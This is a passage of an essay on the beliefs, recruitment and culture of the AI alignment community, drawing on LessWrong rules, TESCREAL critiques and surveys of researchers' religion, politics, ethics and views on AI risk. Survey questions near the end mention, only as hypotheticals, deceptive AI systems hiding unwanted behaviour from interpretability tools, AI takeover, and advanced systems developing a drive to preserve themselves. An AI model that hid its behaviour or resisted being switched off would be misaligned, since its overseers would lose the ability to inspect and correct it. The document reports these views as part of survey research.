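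Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Crisis of Faith*, where he tells readers to question their beliefs with as much effort as a theist would need to give up religion. He asks how anyone dares to believe anything "when Robert Aumann believes in God". Aumann, an Orthodox Jew, won the Nobel prize in economics in 2005. Rationalists often cite his theorem that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing. For Yudkowsky, Aumann shows that great intelligence doesn't protect people from error. But Aumann is also evidence that a religious person can do first-rate work on the theory of rational belief. Yudkowsky could answer that anyone can check a proof, and that his own doubts were about questions nobody can yet settle.

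In the preface to the 2015 book version of the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that one of his mistakes was openly scorning ideas he thought stupid. He still thought his ridicule had helped some readers, but he had come to worry about building communities where people mock unpopular outside views.

### What the founders' institute asked of recruits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was called the Singularity Institute when it began recruiting on LessWrong. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, from 2009, it asked for anyone capable who "seriously aspires to rationality" and is passionate about reducing existential risk. Applicants got bonus points for management experience, social skills, academic publications or "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". An earlier notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, listed some of the same traits,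 but applicants needed only one of them. Yudkowsky had asked for much greater raw ability in *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, a page for people who hoped to help build a self-improving AI.

The 2009 criteria required a value commitment, caring about existential risk, but no particular view about God or the mind. Whether they selected applicants by religious or philosophical belief in practice depends on how the selectors judged rationality, which the notices don't show. A selector persuaded by *Outside the Laboratory* might have counted an applicant's religion against them, while one who looked only at how applicants argued might never have learned of it.

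The institute's choice of where to advertise may have mattered more than its requirements for applicants. Most people who saw a notice on LessWrong in 2009 had come there because they liked Yudkowsky's writing, so the applicants would have been mostly secular even if the selectors had ignored religion.

### LessWrong's rules on religion

By 2013, LessWrong's welcome threads included a note for theists. It described the community as "predominantly atheist, though not completely so", and said that most members respected religious people who kept the usual norms. Newcomers could say they were religious and invite a discussion. But the note also warned that religion might be off-topic in some places. It said that many members had fully considered theism and found it false, so opening with the most common arguments would probably just annoy people.

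This rule mildly restricted topics and explicitly allowed religious people to join. In January 2010, a regular called MrHen had already posted *The Wannabe Rational*, in which he said he believed in God and asked whether he still had a place in the community. Readers gave the post more upvotes than downvotes.

The rule was less even-handed in practice. A commenter in one welcome thread complained that members were happy to discuss how irrational religion is but fairly hostile to anyone who said it isn't. Similarly, a newcomer who works through the reading list, the Sequences, meets repeated arguments that religion is false, and may then learn that the forum isn't the place to reply. One moderator has described LessWrong as not a place to debate whether God is real.

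Members later disagreed about whether the norm had changed. One claimed that atheism had once been explicit policy and that anyone who wrote about religion as bluntly as Yudkowsky had would now be downvoted and censured. Another was surprised by this and thought attacking religion was unproductive, partly because a materialist, reductionist worldview would undermine religion anyway. A third argued that no rule would be comfortable. If the site is polite about religion, religious people will reasonably feel invited to argue for their beliefs, but if moderators delete what they write, atheism starts to look like a dogma rather than a conclusion.

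LessWrong's current guide for new users doesn't mention religion. In it, the moderators compare the site to a mathematics conference, where people assume that everyone knows calculus. They expect members to know ideas such as the conservation of expected evidence, which a Muslim can use as easily as an atheist. Under this rule, if one result of a test would make you more confident in a belief, the opposite result has to make you less confident.

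The moderators read every new member's first post or comment before it appears. They look for a grasp of the basics in the Sequences, or at least nothing that contradicts them, and they prefer posts that build on existing arguments. They say that members may still question common positions, ideally by showing why the existing arguments are wrong. They hold new members who write about AI to a particularly high standard because so many people now come to discuss it.

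So the guide supports an expectation of shared reading but has no belief test. It could still be harder on some people than others. Moderators decide whether a post contradicts the basics, and they might reject a post that assumes the soul exists but accept without comment one that assumes physicalism. Ruth would have little trouble as long as she wrote about AI and didn't mention God.

### How the wider community passes on its ideas

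In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the wider network that grew up around LessWrong and effective altruism. They call it an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe how it develops and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

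They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the community's forums. She takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the forums in her spare time. No one ever asks what she believes, but by the end the community has shaped most of her major decisions.

In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that most of the people the team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Because the work seems urgent, they publish on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. Philanthropies and technology billionaires fund much of this work. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda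 Ahmed*, she adds that some of the funding is used to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive with assumptions from AI safety.

A 2022 competition shows how a prize can spread a way of thinking without requiring a particular conclusion. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It estimated a 15 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if human-level AI arrived. The biggest prizes were for moving its estimates a long way in either direction, but entrants had to express their disagreement as a change in a probability, which suits some worldviews much better than others. The exchange went bankrupt before the fund could award the prizes.

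The study has important limits. Ahmed told Overthink that the team started with the Future Fund when working out who does AI safety. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, so starting with projects his fund supported will turn up a lot of effective altruism. The team also largely left out other communities that worry about AI's harms. They asked alignment researchers about their daily work in a separate project, which Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced along with this one.

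Ahmed also criticizes the people she describes, and in the podcast she called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. The study appeared in a special issue whose editors think a few wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. These views don't make her description wrong, and much of that description matches what LessWrong's moderators say about their own site.

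The ideas that Ahmed and her colleagues call foundational are effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. These are mostly about what is valuable, and someone can hold them while believing in God. The study is therefore good evidence that the community passes on shared values and methods, but little evidence about whether it passes on naturalism. The books that newcomers read have also changed. A student who starts with Ord and MacAskill reads an argument for caring about future people and may never come across Yudkowsky's scientist who believes in spirits.

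### The TESCREAL argument

In their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They also argue that these ideologies descend from the eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the seven in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and the Extropians were an especially optimistic group of them in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI to transform the world abruptly, and cosmists want intelligent life to remake itself and spread through the universe. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism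 and longtermism.

There is good evidence for parts of this history. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky (2000) announced his plan for a self-improving AI in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, which he signed as a member of the Extropy Institute.

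But the paper's original claim was mainly about why people want to build AGI, so using it to explain why people do alignment research requires a further inference. Globaia, which has published a summary of the paper, notes that people connected with these ideologies don't all hold every view in the bundle, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, traces the AI safety movement to the bundle and argues that the movement's neglect of racism follows from its intellectual roots. Silva used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race. About 11 percent mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 percent of the papers on AI ethics.

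The definitions produced part of this result. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Silva acknowledges this and calls the definitions the study's main design decision. The count still shows that the two kinds of work are largely separate, but not that eugenics or transhumanism separated them, since researchers with no such history might also treat discrimination and loss of control as different subjects.

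Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One reason to doubt this is that it covers people who want opposite things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to merging with superhuman machines, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building them. Silva answers that fear of catastrophe has driven people in these movements to try to build AGI first. This fits some of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, but not those who campaign for a ban.

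A more general reply is that the origins of an idea don't settle whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, who did more than almost anyone to create modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist. People can use a significance test without sharing his politics, because they can check the mathematics. The same goes for the case for AI risk, since none of its premises is about IQ or improving the human race.

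The origins of a community's assumptions matter when people haven't written out their reasons. Researchers choose problems partly because everyone around them considers those problems obviously important, and a history like the one Gebru and Torres tell could help explain why. That explanation would be a reason to reconsider the choice and to ask people outside the community what they would have chosen.

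### Company laboratories and universities

Yudkowsky's influence reaches well beyond LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent safety researchers say his writings shaped their thinking, and that academics long considered alignment a fringe subject. So for years, people who wanted to work on alignment had few other places to learn about it. Some of the people who learned from him now lead teams and interview applicants, and they may have kept his idea of what a careful thinker sounds like.

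A company can't openly turn that idea into a belief test. In the United States, federal law forbids employers with 15 or more staff from hiring based on religion, with few exceptions. A manager could still favor candidates who talk in probabilities and mention the right blog posts, but this would also help a religious candidate who had read the same posts. LessWrong's reticence about religion doesn't seem to have carried over to companies either, at least not to Anthropic, where staff and their Christian guests discussed whether a chatbot could be a child of God.

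University student clubs are still one way into the community. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of the revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students determined to save humanity from AI talked about their careers.

But the clubs and forums can't account for most of the research that now appears. In Silva's count, safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of those the ten conferences accepted in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,300). The 2025 total is more than twice the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers. Papers usually have several authors, so many of these authors are probably ordinary machine-learning researchers, and the reviewers who accepted their papers didn't expect them to know the Sequences.

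Some employers closer to the old community now seek people who think differently. Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, says on its hiring page that it wants to add new perspectives and thinking styles. Its example is people with technical ideas about future AI systems, so it may not mean differences in religion or philosophy of mind.

People have also started to propose written norms for alignment research itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles on matters such as disclosing methods and having outsiders verify results. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish much, though they suggest that such checks are uncommon. The principles cover how researchers support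 their claims and don't address what they believe. Navaie starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science. One of these, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim without regard to its author's race, nationality, class or religion. A reviewer who followed it would ignore the doubt Yudkowsky raised about the scientist who believes in spirits.

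## How uniform are alignment researchers in religion, politics and ethics?

Few people have surveyed alignment researchers about their beliefs. One survey covers the politics and moral attitudes of about 125 of them, but there appears to be no published survey of their beliefs about God or the mind. LessWrong readers and effective altruists have answered more questions, though most of them don't do alignment research. A community's reading list is also poor evidence of what its members believe, because a person can read all of Yudkowsky's blog posts and disagree with most of them.

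### AE Studio's survey

In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. AE Studio gave $40 to a good cause for each eligible person who completed the survey, which took about 15 minutes.

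AE Studio published the results as *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 55 percent of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80 percent of the effective altruists. Only four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. The remaining researchers held a variety of views, and so many wrote in their own labels that the company grouped these under "Other".

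Four out of 125 is about 3 percent. If AE Studio had picked the 125 at random from the whole field, the true share of conservatives would probably be between 1 and 8 percent. In Gallup's polls that year, 37 percent of American adults called themselves conservative, though the researchers weren't all American.

AE Studio also used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several separate concerns. This version measured three: traditionalism (roughly, respect for authority, loyalty to one's group and a sense of the sacred), compassion (concern about suffering and unfairness) and liberty (dislike of being controlled). Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, while their liberty scores were spread around the middle. The researchers scored somewhat higher on liberty than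 the effective altruists and somewhat lower on compassion.

The write-up gives no figures on religion, so the traditionalism scores are the nearest substitute. Religious people tend to score higher on traditionalism, so one would expect a secular group to score low. But the scores are an imperfect guide to religion, since a Quaker who distrusts all authority might score low and an atheist army officer might score high.

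Most of the researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Young people and men in the United States are less religious than average, so a group like this would probably be more secular than the public even if alignment had no particular appeal to atheists.

### Who answered?

One commenter, who had started the survey and given up, doubted that the respondents were the people readers would picture as "alignment researchers". The commenter expected them to be mostly junior people who put a low value on their time, and the "organisation leaders" among them to run small, informal groups. People might also have been reluctant to answer a survey from a little-known company, or to answer it frankly.

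AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. The researchers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the nonprofit Redwood Research. The company also pointed out that $40 for 15 minutes is $160 an hour, so even a busy person who gives to charity had good reason to take part.

This is good evidence that the respondents were really researchers, but it doesn't show that they were typical ones. AE Studio listed an employer if at least one respondent was willing to name it, so OpenAI might be on the list because of one person. Google DeepMind, which has one of the larger safety teams, isn't on it. Only about 40 percent of the researchers had been involved for two years or more. AE Studio reports the donation choices of 93 researchers, and 63 of them picked AI Safety Camp or MATS, two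 programmes that train newcomers. I suspect that many of those 63 had recently attended one of the two.

The way AE Studio found people matters more here than inexperience. Anyone who saw the invitation probably already read one of the two forums or knew somebody who did. The growth analysis described earlier implies that there were about 500 full-time technical researchers in 2024, so 125 respondents would be roughly a quarter of the field, or somewhat less once part-timers are excluded. The sample is large but comes from the part of the field where a shared outlook is most likely.

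Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran a much larger survey of effective altruists in the same year, with 2,078 respondents, and its results provide a rough check on AE Studio's. Rethink Priorities found that 70 percent leaned left and 4.5 percent leaned right, whereas AE Studio found that 80 percent of its effective altruists were progressive and under 1 percent were conservative. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since a person can lean right without wanting to be called a conservative. But AE Studio may also have reached people somewhat further to the left than effective altruists in general. If its sample of alignment researchers was skewed in the same way, the field has a few more conservatives than the survey suggests, though probably still not many.

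### LessWrong readers

LessWrong users have run a census of themselves in most years since 2009. The latest, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), describes its demographic questions as "our best view" of who uses the site. It was open from December 2025 until early January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month. The most recent published results appear to be from the previous census, which 279 people answered in December 2024 and early January 2025.

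In that census, 78 percent of respondents were atheists and 11 percent agnostics. Another 5 percent (14 people) described themselves as lukewarm theists and 4 percent (11 people) as committed theists. The previous year's census, with 558 respondents, had similar results. About 67 percent were "atheist and not spiritual", 10 percent "atheist but spiritual", 14 percent agnostic and 4 percent committed theists.

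The share of respondents who are atheist and not spiritual fell from 73.5 percent in 2011 to 70.5 percent in *2022 Survey Results* and 64.4 percent in 2024. But with 279 respondents, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and different people choose to answer each year. The total share of atheists, including spiritual ones, hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

There were only twenty committed theists in the 2023 census, so a few joke answers could distort the figures. To help detect jokers, the census included a question about how likely it was that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Two of the 513 people who answered it said this was practically certain, which is too few jokers to account for the twenty theists.

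The religious minority also differs from the world's religious population. The 2023 respondents included 24 Christians, 16 Jews and 14 Buddhists, but only three Muslims and two Hindus, although about 40 percent of the world's people are Muslim or Hindu. If LessWrong readers resemble alignment researchers, Geoffrey Miller's complaint that alignment neglects religious values applies most to Islam and Hinduism.

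Census respondents also give probabilities, and these vary more than the labels do. In 2024 the median respondent gave a 1 percent chance that God exists, but a quarter of respondents put it at 20 percent or more. The median chance that anything supernatural has ever happened was only 0.1 percent, which looks inconsistent because most people would call God supernatural. A participant in an earlier census suggested that some people may imagine a god who made the universe and then left it alone, and may not count the creation as a supernatural event.

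In ethics, 62 percent of the 2024 respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Another 15 percent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 8 percent favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights. Ruth, the hypothetical theist, would be about as unusual on LessWrong for believing in absolute duties as for believing in God.

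The readers varied much more in their politics. Liberals made up 36 percent, libertarians 28 percent, social democrats 18 percent and conservatives 5 percent, and the rest chose labels such as green or socialist.

One simple way to measure uniformity is to ask how likely it is that two people picked at random gave the same answer. To work this out, square the share who gave each answer and add up the results:

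chance of a match = (share 1)² + (share 2)² + (share 3)² + …

If all atheists count as one group, two randomly chosen LessWrong readers have about a 62 percent chance of matching on religion, compared with 43 percent on ethics and 25 percent on politics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the census offers many more political labels than moral theories, and longer lists make matches rarer. Counting liberals, social democrats, greens, socialists and communists as one group raises the chance of a political match to about 47 percent, which is still well below the figure for religion.

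These figures come mostly from people who aren't alignment researchers. Of those who answered the question in 2024, only 24 percent considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, while 29 percent said "sorta" and 47 percent said no. About 15 percent worked or studied in AI, and many of those may work on something other than alignment.

The census organiser shares many of the individual answers, so someone could compare the religious beliefs of self-described members of the alignment community with everyone else's. But there were only 62 such members, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and some may not be researchers. *ACX Survey Results 2025* has far more respondents, about 5,500 readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog is popular among rationalists, but it covers psychiatry, politics and much else, so its readers are probably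 a worse guide to alignment researchers than LessWrong's are.

### Effective altruists

In Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of effective altruists, 3,567 people took part and about 80 percent were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Rethink Priorities asks about religion only in some years, to save space, and has not done so since. The figure published for 2019 was 86 percent. Rethink Priorities says there was no significant change between the two surveys, so the figures may not count quite the same answers.

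Rethink Priorities' survey of effective altruists asked about politics in both 2022 and 2024. The share leaning left fell from about 77 percent to 70 percent, and the share leaning right rose from 3 percent to 4.5 percent. In 2024 another 12 percent were in the centre and 7 percent were libertarian. Some of the movement was slight. Of the 228 people Rethink Priorities could trace who called themselves left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 61 chose centre left the second time.

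A commenter on the 2022 results thought the word "left" was misleading. The commenter argued that educated people in big cities call themselves left partly to show which group they belong to, and that most effective altruists are really technocratic liberals who have much in common with moderates of the centre and even the centre right. That is plausible, because a single label doesn't show whether someone wants higher taxes or looser planning laws. Another commenter suggested asking about specific but fairly abstract political questions, which would settle the matter better than asking people to label themselves again.

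Effective altruists also agree less about values than they think they do. AE Studio asked its respondents for their own views and for their predictions of the community's views. About 25 percent agreed that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus, but respondents predicted that more than 40 percent would. They also expected the community to rank AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but they themselves gave higher ratings to global health, animal welfare and research into which causes to support.

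Someone familiar with Rethink Priorities' earlier data questioned AE Studio's finding on support for longtermism, suggesting that the most involved effective altruists do favour longtermist causes and that less involved members bring the average down. AE Studio replied that nearly everyone in its sample was highly involved, because it had sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. But it had also left out people doing technical alignment work, who presumably rate AI risk highest, so its sample probably understates support for longtermism among committed effective altruists.

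If the result is even roughly right, people who had spent years among effective altruists misjudged their peers' values, perhaps because the biggest funders and best-known writers were longtermists. An outsider who judges alignment researchers by Eliezer Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom could easily make the same mistake.

### Compared with the public and with scientists

According to Pew Research Center, 4 percent of American adults were atheists in 2023. By that measure, atheists are about twenty times as common among LessWrong readers as in the American public. The surveys' different answer options exaggerate this gap. Pew lets people describe their religion as "nothing in particular", and about a fifth of Americans do. The LessWrong census has no such option, so some people who would choose it in Pew's survey probably call themselves atheists in the census.

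Scientists are a better comparison, because alignment researchers mostly come from scientific and technical subjects. The sociologist Elaine Ecklund surveyed nearly 1,700 natural and social scientists at 21 leading American universities in 2005 and 2006. About 34 percent didn't believe in God, and another 30 percent said they didn't know and had no way of finding out. The most eminent scientists seem to be more secular. Edward Larson and Larry Witham reported in 1998 that, among members of the US National Academy of Sciences who replied to their survey, 72 percent rejected belief in a personal God and 7 percent believed in one.

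Ecklund's later work found much more religious belief among people in scientific jobs generally, most of whom don't work at famous universities. About 36 percent of them said they had no doubt that God exists. Alignment researchers at a company's headquarters might resemble this group, which is much closer to the American public, or the other group of scientists, which is nearly as secular as LessWrong. Many AI researchers also grew up in China or India, and American figures are a poor guide to their beliefs.

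### Beliefs about the mind

Alignment's critics most often assume agreement on questions about the mind, where there is the least evidence. The LessWrong census comes close to asking about dualism in one answer option, "atheist but spiritual," which 13.5 percent of respondents chose in 2024. Many of them probably just meditate or feel awe at the night sky. But a participant in an early census recalled that the form had defined "spiritual" as something like believing in mental things with no non-mental parts. Any respondents who still read it that way reject Yudkowsky's reductionism about minds, and a naturalistic dualist like David Chalmers could choose the same option.

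Respondents to the 2024 census also estimated the probability that we are living in a computer simulation, and the median answer was 15 percent. Respondents presumably know that they are conscious, so if they think they might be simulated, they should think it at least as likely that a simulated mind can be conscious, unless they are imagining a real brain connected to a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*. A firm follower of John Searle would have to answer close to zero. So the typical reader at least takes computationalism seriously, though an answer of 15 percent is far from showing that they are convinced of it.

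We can't infer the readers' other philosophical views from their atheism. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 67 percent accepted or leaned towards atheism, but only 52 percent favoured physicalism about the mind. On consciousness in particular, 33 percent favoured functionalism, the family of views that includes computationalism, and 22 percent favoured dualism. Even if every functionalist were an atheist, about a third of the philosophers would be atheists who don't favour functionalism.

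AI researchers in general seem more open to machine consciousness. In 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported a survey of 582 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, a 70 percent chance that they would by 2100 and a 10 percent chance that they never would. The median respondent in a comparison sample of Americans gave 30, 60 and 25 percent. Few of these researchers can be certain that consciousness requires a soul or a living body. But some may think the right physical structure matters as well as the right program, so the figures don't show how many are computationalists.

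The table compares these groups. Question wording differed between the surveys, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Group | God or religion | Politics | Ethics | Mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio, 2024) | No figures | About 55% progressive, 3% conservative | Low on traditionalism, high on compassion | No figures |
| LessWrong readers (2024) | 78% "atheist", 11% "agnostic", 9% "theist" | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative | 62% consequentialist, 15% virtue ethics, 8% deontologist | Median 15% chance of living in a simulation |
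| Effective altruists (religion 2022, politics 2024) | 80% "atheist, agnostic or non-religious" | 70% left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning | About 25% want longtermist causes to come first (AE Studio) | No figures |
| Academic philosophers (2020) | 67% "accept or lean towards" atheism, 19% theism | 53% favour socialism, 30% capitalism | 31% consequentialist, 37% virtue ethics, 32% deontologist | 52% physicalist; on consciousness, 33% functionalist and 22% dualist |
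| Scientists at leading US universities (2005–06) | 34% don't believe in God, 30% don't know | No figures here | No figures here | No figures here |
| AI researchers (published 2025) | No figures here | No figures here | No figures here | Median 70% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 |
| American adults (various years) | 4% call themselves atheists | 37% conservative, 25% liberal | No figures here | Median 60% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 |

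LessWrong readers differ most clearly from professional philosophers in ethics. They are about twice as likely to favour consequentialism and about a quarter as likely to favour deontology. They are only somewhat more secular than the philosophers.

### A guess, and a better survey

The best way at present to estimate alignment researchers' religious views is to combine figures for neighbouring groups. If half of the researchers resemble LessWrong readers and half resemble scientists at leading universities, about 56 percent would be atheists, roughly 20 percent would be agnostics, and nearly a quarter would hold some kind of religious or spiritual belief. If nearly all of them resemble LessWrong readers, the share with such beliefs falls to about 11 percent. Both estimates are guesses, but in either case the field would be far more secular than the American public, and would still include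 at least a hundred believers if its size is close to the 1,100 people estimated for 2025.

A proper survey of alignment researchers wouldn't be hard to run. Dreksler and her colleagues found their AI researchers through published papers, and the same method would work with the safety papers that now appear at the main AI conferences. That would reach people who never visit the forums, though it would miss those who do policy work or don't publish. Using Bourget and Chalmers's questions about God, consciousness and ethics would make the results directly comparable with those for philosophers. It would be better not to mention religion in the invitation, because people with strong feelings about it would be the most likely to reply.

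## Do alignment researchers agree about AI, and with whom do they work?

Alignment researchers are probably much more secular than the public and further to the left, and many of them first read about AI risk in the same few books and forums. They mostly agree that AI could be extremely dangerous, partly because people who doubt this rarely take up the work. But they disagree a good deal about what the danger is, how likely it is and what to do about it.

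### Disagreement among experts who accept the risk

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published the 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer looked for varied opinions and backgrounds, but everyone chosen accepted to some extent that AI could be an existential risk. The interviews therefore show how much such people can disagree, but not how common each opinion is.

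Seven of the researchers expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Seven emphasised regulation, and two others were unenthusiastic about it. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it. These numbers include only people who raised each subject, so the rest might hold either view.

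The interviewees also feared different things. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5 percent, so she wanted companies to release their models openly. Another interviewee saw open release as the main danger. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems that don't follow society's rules would destroy people's trust in banks and courts until the economy collapsed. Alex Turner pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean by a short request, and he thought that if an AI ever takes over, it will be because a person told it to.

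Several of these disputes are about how far to trust a long argument that nobody has tested, and none is about God or souls. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract reasoning, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, arguing that researchers had no capable models to experiment on at the time, though he too now prefers experiments.

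Four interviewees complained that many people in the field adopt the opinions of a few leaders. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that people often do this without noticing. If he is right, the agreement that does exist is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hundred people who took an opinion from Bostrom don't add much evidence beyond Bostrom's own reasons for it.

### The field's leaders

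In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a small summit for leaders in existential risk work answered a survey and agreed to let the organisers publish the results. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. They also estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and the range was 2027 to 2045.

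They came closest to agreeing on the need for more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59, 43 wanted this. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the field's original concern. Nearly all of that lean came from people who expected very capable AI after 2032.

One critic thought the survey's results mostly reflected whom the organisers had invited. The critic said the organisers had chosen guests who shared the outlook of a network centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this network accounts for about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk. The organisers had also asked guests to read memos by prominent members of the network, some of which recommended more work on human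 takeovers. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, but replied that the guests' own votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many guests had probably answered the survey before reading them.

Another critic listed five clusters of people who worry about existential risk but don't fit that network:

- MIRI and those who think like it
- campaigners for a pause
- academic machine-learning researchers
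- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions affect one another
- Anthropic, which the critic thought more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented at the summit. The list is only one person's impression, but MIRI and Anthropic do differ, even though many people in both learned about AI risk from the same writers. MIRI's Yudkowsky wants a ban on superhuman AI, while Anthropic is among the companies that build the most capable systems.

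### Polls on suffering and compassion

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) wants AI systems to care about every being that can suffer. In 2026 it put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers. It then posted those statements and one more on the EA Forum, where readers cast 1,444 votes. People answered on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

The panel's average answer was +1.2, and the readers' was −1.2, on the statement that an extra unit of effort would do more good against "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) than against existential risks. The panel was also deeply divided, with a standard deviation of 3.2, about what would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each point on the scale. Readers were nearly as divided over whether AI safety neglects the suffering of animals and possible digital minds, but 89 percent of them wanted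 compassion to be among the traits that developers try to give AI.

The two groups also differed on the technical question of whether deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. While 84 percent of the readers thought they would, the panel was close to evenly split, and some members said it would depend on how developers trained the system.

The panel is a poor sample of alignment researchers. By one commenter's count, about seven of its 14 members mainly studied animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML accepted the criticism. The readers were all visitors to a forum for effective altruists, though CaML had also advertised the polls elsewhere.

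Some of the disagreement was about words. People who said the field neglects non-human suffering tended to compare the work with the amount of suffering, while those who denied it compared the work with how little most people care. When CaML asked for votes on one set of polls, a respondent said he couldn't answer, partly because he didn't know what "animal suffering" meant. He believes consciousness, in the sense of an inner feeling, doesn't exist. A person's theory about the mind rarely affects what they say about alignment so directly, and here the question was about who can suffer rather than how to control a machine.

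### Tools or agents?

Most people who build AI don't work on alignment. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), and the results show which opinions experts hold together. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on safety.

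Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to want very capable AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophes.

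These clusters are tendencies, and many people fit neither. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The table gives average agreement for some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
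| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that is better at science than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Every average published for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so it seems only seven answered these questions. Most had come through one fellowship in Cambridge.

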